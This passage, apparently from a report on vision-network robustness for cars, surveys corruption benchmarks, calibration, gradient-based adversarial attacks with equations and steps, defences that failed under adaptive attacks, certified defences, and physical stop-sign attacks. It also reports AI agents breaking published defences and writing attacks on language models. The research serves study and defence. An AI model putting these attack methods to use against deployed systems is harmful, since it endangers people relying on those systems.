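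ObjectNet tests a similar weakness with real photographs of household objects at unusual angles and in unusual places. DINOv2 classified 87.3% of images correctly on the standard ImageNet test but only 66.4% on ObjectNet. The newer DINOv3 scored 88.4% and 79.0%, reducing the gap by more than half. ObjectNet also covers fewer classes and varies the background, so the gap does not measure the effect of pose alone.

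### Steering, detection and damaged signs

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tested three networks that had done well in a contest to predict steering angles from a car's front camera. Their program, DeepTest, altered recorded images by adding rain or fog, changing the brightness or tilting the picture slightly. It also searched for combinations of changes that activated as many of a network's units as possible. Nobody had labelled the altered images, so the program relied on the fact that fog does not change where the road goes. It reported an error when

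$$(\hat\theta-\theta_t)^2>\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}$$

where θ̂ is the human driver's steering angle, θₜ is the network's angle for the altered image and MSE is the network's average squared error on the original images. For the main count, λ was 5.

DeepTest reported 6,339 errors across three networks, and the researchers judged 130 of them to be false alarms. Rambo had the lowest error of the three on ordinary images, but it produced 4,112 reports in fog, almost two-thirds of all reports, while the others produced 201 and 135. In rain, Rambo had the fewest reports, with 27 against 650 and 64. The networks' error on ordinary images did not predict either difference.

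The total depends on the threshold and on how many altered images the program tried, so it is not a failure rate. Doubling λ to 10 cuts the fog reports for all three networks from 4,448 to 2,801. The tests also used only recordings, so a bad steering angle never moved the car or changed the next image. Tian and colleagues then retrained one network on some of the altered images, which reduced its squared error in fog from 0.18 to 0.10 without making it worse on the originals. But the fog in both the training and test images came from Photoshop, and real fog may differ.

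Object detectors, which find and label the objects in a scene, also lost a lot of accuracy when Michaelis and colleagues (2019) added simulated noise, blur and weather to images, including street scenes. The best recent detectors do much better on unusual pictures. A detector built on DINOv3 scores 65.6 out of 100 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and 66.4 on COCO-O, which contains the same kinds of object under six types of distribution shift. The trend among earlier detectors would have predicted only about 30 on COCO-O. Three competing systems lost less than two points each. The two collections contain different pictures, so equal scores do not prove that the shift has no effect on accuracy, and neither collection was made for driving. The DINOv3 system also needs a 7-billion-weight network and large images, which require a lot of computation for a car that has to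 process many images a second.

Road signs fade, rust and crack, so their appearance changes even in clear weather. For *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 2,272 pictures of damaged signs and 2,257 of intact ones to train AdvWT, a program that adds realistic damage to a picture of any sign. A classifier with ordinary training recognised 90.1% of signs with real damage. Adding standard corruptions to its training images raised this to 93.4%, and adding AdvWT's damage raised it to 95.4%, with fewer than half the errors of ordinary training. Two other classifiers in the paper scored 96.5% and 99.6% on their ordinary test signs, so real damage probably lowers accuracy by several percentage points.

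The paper's most striking results come from a different experiment, in which AdvWT starts with random damage, tries 30 variations at each of up to 15 increasing strengths, and keeps whatever lowers the classifier's confidence most. It fooled eight classifiers 91% of the time on average on one collection of signs and 93% on another. In the trade-press report *SeoulTech develops AI framework to assess vision-system robustness*, Awan (2026) writes that the work demonstrates how naturally occurring damage can mislead vision systems. The work does show this, but for about one damaged sign in ten, while the rates above 90% are for damage that AdvWT selected because it misleads.

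### Confidence in changed images

Networks usually attach a confidence score to each answer. A car can use this score to decide when to slow down, rely on another sensor or hand control to the driver. An error can trigger these responses only if the network gives it low confidence.

Suppose a network misreads 300 of 1,000 images in glare, and the car alerts the driver whenever the network's confidence is below 80%. If 270 of the errors fall below that threshold, the car misses 30. If only 60 do, it misses 240, although the network's accuracy is the same in both cases. Raising the threshold catches more errors, but it also interrupts the driver more often when the network is right.

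Researchers check confidence by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

where group b contains n_b of the N answers. If a network is 90% confident on average in a group but right only 60% of the time, that group contributes a gap of 30 points.

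In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy five vision-language models lose under simulated glare, fog, motion blur and a partly covered lens. These models answer written questions about images, and some developers want to use them for driving. The researchers chose models with no more than 10 billion weights because a car needs quick answers. Two of the five, DriveFusionQA and Nvidia's Alpamayo, were built for driving.

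On 1,000 questions from French driving theory tests, no model lost more than 2.2 points when the pictures were degraded, and DriveFusionQA improved slightly in every condition. These small changes are weak evidence of robustness, because the models may have made little use of the pictures. They got only 46% to 56% right on clear pictures, with two to four answers to choose from, and earlier studies had found that such models can often give a plausible answer from the wording alone.

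Questions about objects in street scenes from Boston and Singapore depended more on what the cameras showed. In glare, the accuracy of the model Qwen3.5 fell from 42.1% to 29.5%, and its calibration error rose from 49.5 to 63.4 points. Errors this large suggest that the model was overconfident throughout. If so, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which is about 92% on clear images and 93% in glare. Its confidence therefore barely changed, although it gave nearly a third fewer correct answers. By the same calculation, the average confidence of another model, Gemma4, was 93% in both conditions, while its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 29.8%.

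Constant overconfidence would be easy to fix by lowering every confidence score, provided that right answers still ranked above wrong ones. Mammen and colleagues tested this ranking with an uncertainty score that also accounts for how much the image contributed to the answer. For the model LLaVA-OneVision on clear street scenes, a randomly chosen right answer ranked above a randomly chosen wrong one 64.7% of the time. In glare this fell to 52.1%, close to chance, so no threshold would separate the errors well. But with a partly covered lens, Alpamayo's ranking improved from 51.7% to 60.5% even as its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 43.6%.

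Higher accuracy does not necessarily make a model's confidence more reliable. A method that highlights the relevant parts of the picture raised Alpamayo's accuracy on the theory questions by about seven points, but its confidence became less reliable.

### Larger models and more data

The older experiments used small networks. Larger models trained on more data have largely solved the problem for several kinds of change. Besides the gains on corruptions and unusual scenes, PEcore now correctly classifies 89.0% of ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because networks misclassified them.

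In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) question what these gains mean. Large web image datasets already contain noise, blur, fog and JPEG damage, so the corruptions in ImageNet-C are no longer new to a network trained on them. This is not a problem for a carmaker whose roads resemble the training data, but it matters for conditions that nobody thought to include in that data.

Li and colleagues invented six distortions that are very rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from many tiny pictures or covering it with unrelated stickers. They tested 58 networks on 16 broad classes of object. One large network trained on web data was right 99.8% of the time on plain pictures, but only 88.2% when a checkerboard pattern altered the brightness, 45.2% on the mosaics and 24.6% on the pictures with stickers. After further training on the same distortions, it scored 97.8%, 80.6% and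 67.4%. The distorted pictures had therefore contained enough information for it to do better, but it had not learned to handle changes in general.

Li and colleagues showed the distorted pictures to 19 volunteers, and the best networks matched or beat the best volunteer on most distortions. But networks and people often failed on different pictures, so a driver can't tell which scenes the car's network will get wrong by judging which ones look confusing.

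The amount of data alone explains little of the improvement. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports failure rates on ImageNet-C for CLIP networks, which learn from captioned pictures. For a small version, raising the training set from 400 million web pictures to 2 billion lowered the average failure rate only from 38.4% to 37.5%. Training on a different 400 million pictures, chosen by OpenAI, gave 35.6%. A larger network trained on OpenAI's collection failed much less often, at 24.8%. The best CLIP network averaged 21.7%, but its failure rate rose from 7.2% on the mildest image changes to 40.8% on the strongest.

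Larger models are not always more robust to image corruption. Web-DINO and DINOv3 both have 7 billion weights, but Web-DINO's corruption score is 31.2 and DINOv3's is 19.6 (lower is better). EVA-CLIP has 18 billion weights and scores 33.0. DINOv3 is weaker than PEcore at recognising traffic signs, a task that matters for driving. With a simple classifier added, DINOv3 recognised 87.5% of German traffic signs and PEcore recognised 94.8%.

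Some accuracy gaps between groups of pictures have also narrowed slowly. On a test that groups pictures by income, SEERv2, an earlier network with 10 billion weights, scored 86.6 for the highest-income group and 59.7 for the lowest. DINOv3 scores 90.9 and 69.6, which narrows the gap from 27 points to 21, but it is still less accurate on pictures from poorer places.

### How often each condition occurs

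Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruptions as an average over the conditions a network meets, weighted by how often they occur in the world. Their score gives all 15 the same weight, so fog counts exactly as much as JPEG compression. An engineer who wants an expected error rate for a car needs the real weights:

$$\text{error rate}=\sum_c p_c\,e_c$$

where p_c is the share of driving done in condition c and e_c is the error rate in that condition. Benchmarks supply only e_c, and only for simulated versions of the conditions.

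Which of two networks is better can depend on how common each weather condition is. Suppose network A makes errors on 4% of images in clear weather and 50% in fog, and network B on 6% and 20%. If 1% of driving is in fog, A has the lower overall error rate, about 4.5% against 6.1%. If 10% is in fog, B has the lower rate, 7.4% against 8.6%. The two rates are equal when 6.25% of driving is in fog, so a desert city and a foggy coast may need different networks.

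Most benchmarks also test each image separately. On the road, the same fog or low sun affects thousands of consecutive images, so a car cannot rely on the next image to correct an error in the last. Hendrycks and Dietterich made a second benchmark of short sequences, in which a photograph gradually tilts or brightens, and counted how often a network's answer changed from one frame to the next. Each sequence is still generated from a single photograph, and the benchmark doesn't include a radar that might detect an obstacle or a driver who might brake. Evidence of whether such errors cause harm must come from other records, such as investigations of crashes in glare and fog, or of false matches from poor-quality face images.

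## Deliberate attacks on digital images and the defences they tested

Fog and blur alter an image in the same way whichever network processes it, but an attacker looks for the change that most harms a particular network. Measuring the damage an attacker can do therefore requires searching for that change. Researchers have good search methods for digital images and have used them against hundreds of defended networks. The results are the main evidence on the fourth premise, that deliberate search leads to defences that work.

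### Finding the worst permitted change

Suppose that a white-box attacker has an image x with correct label y and knows the network's weights θ. The attacker wants the change δ that raises the network's loss the most without exceeding the perturbation limit ε:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)$$

The condition under the maximum means that no single pixel value may change by more than ε. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so a value of 100 on the ordinary scale from 0 to 255 may become any whole number from 92 to 108. With 17 choices for each of an image's 3,072 values, there are about 10 to the power 3,780 possible images, which is too many to test them all.

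Attackers therefore follow the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how quickly the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights. The standard method, projected gradient descent, works as follows:

1. Start from the original image or a random image within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Raise each value that has a positive gradient by a small step α, and lower each value that has a negative one by the same amount.
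4. Move any value that has passed the limit back to the nearest permitted one.
5. Repeat from the second step, often dozens of times.

In symbols, each round computes

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\bigl(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_t,y;\theta)\bigr)$$

where Π stands for the return to the permitted range.

The single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is the special case with one step of size ε. It assumes that the gradient at the original image still gives the right direction at the edge of the allowed range. Smaller steps let the attacker correct the direction along the way. With a step of 2, a pixel value of 100 might rise to 102 and then 104, but return to 102 because changes elsewhere in the image have reversed the pixel's effect on the loss.

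The answer is only approximate, because the loss can have many peaks and the search climbs a nearby one that may not be the highest. Testers therefore restart the search from several random images. An attacker who cannot see the weights can estimate the gradient by submitting slightly different images and comparing the model's outputs. The method also works on newer kinds of model. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* applies it to a model that receives a picture of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?"

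Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to such attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, includes one with ordinary training for comparison. That network classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones.

### Training on attacked images

Madry, Makelov and colleagues put the attacker's problem inside the training procedure in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Their version of adversarial training minimises the average loss after an attacker has done the worst to each image:

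$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,\theta)$$

In practice the developer alternates between the two problems. For each small batch of images, the developer holds the weights fixed and runs projected gradient descent to find damaging changes, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. An attack with seven steps needs seven extra gradient calculations per batch, so training takes about eight times as long. Training against a weak attack is faster, but the network may learn to resist only that attack.

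Madry and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 46% on CIFAR-10. Years of stronger attacks have lowered the figure only slightly, to 44.04% on RobustBench, which lists the network's clean accuracy as 87.14%. The network still misclassifies most attacked images, but the robustness first reported for it was nearly correct, which was unusual at the time.

By 2022, later developers had raised the best robust accuracy on the leaderboard to 58.04% with the same network design and no extra training images. Larger networks and synthetic training images raised it further. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.71% with a network trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the 50,000 real ones in CIFAR-10. So a little under half of the improvement since 2017 came from better training methods alone, and the rest came with larger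 networks and more data.

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A network that resists small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker rotates the image or makes large changes to a few pixels. *Auto-ART* describes a test of 16 defended networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Under the most damaging attack for each network, accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

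### Defences that hid their errors

Other defences looked much better than adversarial training at first. In 2015, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation and reported that it cut the success rate of an attack on one network from 95% to under 0.5%.

The method changes how a network turns its scores into probabilities. During training, the developer divides all the scores by a large number called the temperature, perhaps 100, so the network learns to produce much larger scores. The developer then trains a second network on the first one's probabilities, at the same temperature. After training, the developer sets the temperature back to 1, but the scores stay large.

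Distillation deprives a gradient attack of the information it needs. If the right class scores 5 higher than the wrong class in an ordinary two-class network, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.7%, and small changes to the image alter that probability. After distillation, the difference might be 500, which makes the probability of the wrong class so small that a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds it to zero. The gradient of the loss is then also zero, so the attack cannot find a way to change the image, although an equally small change may still cause an error.

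Carlini and Wagner got round this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) by working with the scores themselves. To make the network choose a target class t, they minimised

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,\max\Bigl(\max_{i\ne t}Z_i(x+\delta)-Z_t(x+\delta),\ 0\Bigr)$$

where Z is the list of scores before the network converts them to probabilities. The first term keeps the change small. The second stays positive until the target class has the highest score, and the constant c sets the balance between them. The attack succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation.

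In 2017 the same two researchers turned to detectors, which try to recognise and reject attacked images, and bypassed ten of them. Their main technique was to include the detector in the objective, so that they searched for an image that the classifier would get wrong and the detector would accept. Researchers call an attack designed around a particular defence an adaptive attack.

Then Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, which are missing, random or useless to the attacker. The researchers' new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Adversarial training was among the defences they did not break.

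For example, a defence may round every pixel value to one of 16 levels before the network processes the image. A tiny change to a value usually leaves its rounded level the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But the levels are only 17 brightness steps apart, so an attacker who may move a value by 8 steps can push nearly half of all values to the next level. The attacker finds the right direction by applying the rounding when computing the network's answer but ignoring it when computing the gradient. This direction is good enough because rounded values are close to the originals. If a defence adds random changes, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

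By 2018, attackers had broken distillation, the ten detectors and the seven defences from the conference, 18 defences in all. Developers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but many did it badly. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, most of which had already been through some adaptive test. By 2025, later analysis had shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

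Some newer defences use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to add noise to an image and then remove it, to try to remove the attack too. Early tests gave good results. According to *Auto-ART*, Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that the tests used incorrect gradients and too few random draws, and that the defence failed once both mistakes were corrected.

### Why a failed attack proves little

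One damaging image within the limit proves that a network can fail there, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such image exists, because a search of 100 steps visits only 100 of those 10 to the power 3,780 images. The search may also have stopped at a minor peak, followed a useless gradient or contained a programming mistake, and in each case the tester sees a high robust accuracy.

Some of these faults show up in the attack results. An attacker with no perturbation limit can replace the whole image, so the attack should always succeed, and if it doesn't, it is faulty. An attack that takes repeated steps should succeed at least as often as a single-step attack, and a white-box attack at least as often as a black-box one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, recommends checks of this kind. Passing them makes a robustness claim more credible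 but doesn't prove it.

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack (2020) to remove the tester's choices from robustness testing. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss function. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth uses no gradients and instead changes randomly chosen squares of the image, keeping the changes that raise the loss. An image counts towards a network's robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended networks. In all but one case, according to *Auto-ART*, they found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

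RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank networks. It generally admits only networks with usable gradients and no random element, because AutoAttack is less reliable on others. Four entries on its CIFAR-10 list have clean accuracies between 89% and 94% but robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, which shows how wrong earlier claims of robustness could be.

A defence can pass a fixed test without being robust. *MeanSparse* (2024) proposes an addition to networks that have already had adversarial training. When a feature inside the network is close to its average value over the training images, the method replaces it with that average, so that an attacker cannot exploit small variations there. This also makes the gradient zero in that range, much as rounding does.

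Networks with MeanSparse ranked first under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Testers then replaced MeanSparse with a smooth substitute when calculating gradients. The table compares the robust accuracy of three networks with and without MeanSparse. Its last row shows a 2021 defence that added a block based on differential equations. Testers attacked this defence with images designed on the original network.

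| Addition to the network | Without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, larger CIFAR-10 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, smaller CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential-equation block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In every row of these figures from RobustBench and its CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the addition seemed to help under the standard test but left the network slightly worse than before under an adapted one. RobustBench had marked the AutoAttack result for the differential-equation block as potentially unreliable, but not the one for MeanSparse. A buyer who relied on the standard test would have paid for extra components that gave no measurable protection.

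### Proofs in place of attacks

Certified defences avoid this uncertainty because they come with a proof. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each and runs the network on all of them. It then returns the most common class.

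Suppose that the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, that the top class has a probability of at least p_A, and that no other class has a probability above p_B. Then the answer stays the same for every change of total length less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Bigr)$$

Length is again the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

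Suppose σ is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the top class has a probability of at least 0.99, and every other class has a probability of at most 0.01. The two inverse values are then 2.326 and −2.326. Multiplying their difference, 4.652, by σ/2, or 0.25, gives a certified radius of about 1.16.

The proof works because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so most of the votes must stay the same. The attacker's best case is a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the change. Even then, after a change of length r, the top class keeps a probability of at least

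$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma\bigr)$$

In the example this reaches one half when r is 1.16, so the top class wins the vote for any smaller r. Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to a flat boundary also gives 1.16 when 1% of noisy copies are wrong. This number only estimates the distance to the nearest error for an ordinary network, but it is a guaranteed minimum for a system that takes a vote over noisy copies.

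A radius of 1.16 allows only a small total change. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount, the guarantee holds up to about 5/255, short of the usual limit of 8/255. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius allows less than one brightness step per value. If the attacker instead turns single values from black to white, the guarantee covers one such change but not two, which together have a length of 1.41. Even a small sticker is therefore far outside the guarantee. Rotation and fog usually are too, because they change many pixel values at once.

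The guarantee also depends on the true probability of the top class, which the system can only estimate from a sample of noisy copies. To be 99.9% sure that this probability is at least 0.99, the system needs 688 copies of each image, even if the network gives the same answer for every one. For a camera that takes 30 images a second, the network would have to run more than 20,000 times a second.

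More noise allows a larger certified radius but lowers accuracy, because it makes objects harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images as correct at a radius of 0.5. The certificate alone doesn't show that an answer is right. If the network mistakes a lorry for open sky in 99% of noisy copies, the certificate guarantees the same wrong answer for any change to the image within the radius.

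Other methods calculate how far a permitted change could move the values in each layer, and hence the final scores. RobustBench includes one small network with a proof of this type. Its developers proved that it classifies at least 32.24% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under any attack within the limit of 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.64%, so the true figure must lie between the two. This is a far more precise result than an attack alone can establish. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, about half the usual figure for networks with adversarial training.

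Software that checks such proofs can also be wrong. *Auto-ART* cites SoundnessBench, a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verification programs. Even a correct proof covers only one network's answer to one image and doesn't show what the rest of the car will do with that answer.

### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on defences usually report clean accuracy and robust accuracy, but not how well an undefended network would have done. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for all 186 defended networks on RobustBench, using published accuracies for the undefended networks. It compares defended networks with the best undefended network for the same images, and also with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the defence.

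| Images and attack limit | Networks | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Points below best ordinary network | Points below similar ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

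The last column is the fairer estimate of the accuracy a developer gives up, but it is rough. For 94 networks, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of the same design, so he used a related design instead. When he left those out, the CIFAR-100 gap shrank from 17.5 to 14.0 points, with only ten networks remaining. The other gaps changed little. The accuracies for ordinary networks also come from different laboratories with different training methods, and he proposes training both versions under the same conditions.

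The best defences lose less accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the limit of 8/255, the ten most robust networks are on average 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary one, half the gap for the whole group. On CIFAR-100, the gap for the top ten is much larger, at 21.2 points. The theoretical reasons for a conflict between accuracy and robustness do not predict how large it must be. These differences suggest that much of the loss depends on the training data and the task.

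Combining networks can further reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness. MixedNUTS, an entry on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, mixes the answers of an ordinary network and a robust one. It has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the top-ranked single network, though MixedNUTS also had extra training data.

Bunzel lists a network with MeanSparse as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The adapted attack later reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%. The 2024 network without MeanSparse now ranks first, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Bunzel found no entry newer than 2024 when he compiled his benchmark in July 2026, and none of the top entries on the current list is newer. Either progress on this task has slowed or developers have stopped submitting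 their networks.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If an attacker alters a share q of all images, a network with clean accuracy a and robust accuracy r gets

$$(1-q)\,a+q\,r$$

right overall. The best ordinary network on CIFAR-10 has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, and its robust accuracy is probably close to zero. The top robust network overtakes it when more than about 7% of images are under attack. Against an ordinary network of similar design, with 95.34% clean accuracy, the threshold is about 2%. Few cameras are likely to face attacks on that scale. The calculation counts every error equally, however, and an attacker would choose the few images on which an error does most harm. A face recognition system at a locked door might justify the cost even if only one visitor in 10,000 tried to deceive it.

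### Attacks by AI agents

Breaking a defence used to require an expert who could read its code and adapt an attack to it. Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could do this work. One part of their benchmark contains 24 defences rewritten as clear exercises for a course on the subject, and the other contains 51 implementations from researchers' published code.

To find the second group, the team narrowed about 612,000 papers down to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours of work, so only 46 papers were left. The usual reasons were that the code depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. Developers who want to use or check a published defence will often have the same problem.

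The agent received the code and 1,000 images. It worked in four stages:

1. Get the defended network to run on an image.
2. Make its gradient usable.
3. Try a single gradient step.
4. Extend it to repeated steps.

The team counted a defence as broken if the agent cut its accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy. This is a lower bar than the near-total failure that human attackers often achieve.

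The agent's success on the exercises was a poor guide to its success on real defences. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke fewer of the exercises (54%) but more of the real defences (21%).

Most failures on real code happened before the attack itself began. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and obtained usable gradients for 22. Its single-step attack worked on 13 and its multi-step attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the software library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that the old version lacked. This is not evidence that those defences are robust.

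Results had improved by the July 2025 version of the paper, in which Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. Their best combination of agents reached 87% and 37%. The work cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. These models are now more than a year old, and current agents are much better at running and repairing unfamiliar code, the step at which most of the earlier attempts failed. Today's success rate on the real defences is probably well above 37%.

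Agents have also begun to improve the attack methods themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent wrote and refined programs for attacking language models and found algorithms that outperformed existing ones. The attacks used text, but the task resembled an attack on a vision network in giving the attacker full access to the weights and a score to improve.

Attacks on images may require less human skill than attacks on text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) overturned 12 defences for language models with adaptive attacks. It reports that simple gradient methods break image defences far more effectively than people working by hand, whereas skilled people still find attacks on language models that automated methods miss. An attacker of a commercial vision system therefore needs the neural network and modest computing power more than rare expertise. The company selling the system can run the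 same attacks before the product goes on sale.

### Defences that came from studying attacks

Some protection doesn't need attack research. A developer can add rain, noise and damaged signs to the training images after seeing how often networks fail on them. Adversarial training does need it, because it trains the network on damaging changes that an attack method must first find. The best defended CIFAR-10 network scores 73.71%, compared with 0.0% for an ordinary one, because researchers built attacks and then trained against them.

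Certified defences depended less on particular attack programs. Randomised smoothing requires only adding noise to images, which developers had done in training long before 2013. But its guarantee concerns how much an image can change before the network's answer changes, a question that arose from adversarial examples. Attack research also led to the tests that distinguished these defences from detectors, distillation and other methods that had seemed to work. Without adaptive attacks, a developer in 2016 would have had good reason to prefer defensive distillation to adversarial training, since it needed less computation and its reported results were far better.

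The record therefore supports the fourth premise, but only for a narrow class of problems. Adversarial training has withstood nine years of attacks by people who know exactly how it works. Its best results are on images 32 pixels square, under a limit that many real attackers would have no reason to respect, and it still fails on about a quarter of the attacked images. A system that makes thousands of decisions a day could not rely on it alone. Dozens of other defences failed, so a new one deserves little trust until independent attackers have had time to work on it.

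## Attacks with real objects, from laboratory models to cars on sale

An attack on a passing car has to keep working as the car approaches and the view shifts. In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether this was possible. Such attacks have since worked in laboratories, with commercially available cameras and with a test vehicle. One team tried attacks on four popular car models, and most of the attacks failed.

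### The dispute of 2017

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that the photographs still fooled a classifier. They had held the phone close to the page, facing it almost straight on. Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that a car's camera views a sign from many distances and angles.

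Lu and colleagues photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of the pictures and altered them in three ways to defeat YOLO, a widely used object detector. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them again from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to a few metres from a full-size sign. At 0.5 metres, the most effective alteration cut the detection rate from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 metres, it had almost no effect: YOLO detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would misread an altered sign only within a small range of distances, and that its images from other distances would correct the mistake.

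The experiment was small, and the detector was poor. It missed 72% of unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so an attack could do harm on only 28 signs. Distance did not always weaken the attacks. When the team used signs altered to fool a separate sign classifier, one attack method reduced detection to 70% of the normal rate at 0.5 metres and to 23% at 1.5 metres. The patterns on these signs were coarser, so they survived the longer distance better. None of the attacks had been designed to work from more than one viewpoint. Lu and colleagues recognised this gap and asked whether anyone could make an object that deceives a network under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be just a curiosity.

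Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered by including the changes of viewpoint in the search. An ordinary attack looks for a change that works on one image. Theirs looks for an altered object x′ that works on average over a whole set T of possible views:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Bigl[\log P\bigl(y^{*}\mid t(x')\bigr)-\lambda\, d\bigl(t(x'),t(x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

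Here t is one view, with its own angle, distance and lighting, and y* is the wrong answer the attacker wants. The first term rewards a high probability for that answer. The second penalises visible differences d from the original object x, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A pattern that works only at one distance scores badly because it fails in most views.

In simulation, the method made 1,000 flat images that produced the chosen wrong label in 96.4% of random views. The team then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball, each with a surface pattern designed to produce a random wrong label, and photographed each 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as something else wrong in 16. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59 and made other mistakes in 31. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

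That settled the question Lu and colleagues had asked, at least for this kind of network. Athalye and colleagues also claimed to have shown a practical concern for real-world systems, but their experiment could not establish this, because they had full access to a laboratory classifier and did not test the turtle from a moving car. They also found that an object generally has to be changed more to fool the classifier from a wider range of views.

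### Stickers on stop signs

That same summer, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) published the best-known physical attack in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier report a different sign, which they had chosen in advance. They too designed the pattern to work under varying conditions. The classifier reported the chosen sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving vehicle.

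The stickers failed in about one frame in seven, and they confused a classifier, with no vehicle acting on its output. Later accounts sometimes overstated this result. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) states that such a sign can confuse an autonomous vehicle "from any distance and viewpoint".

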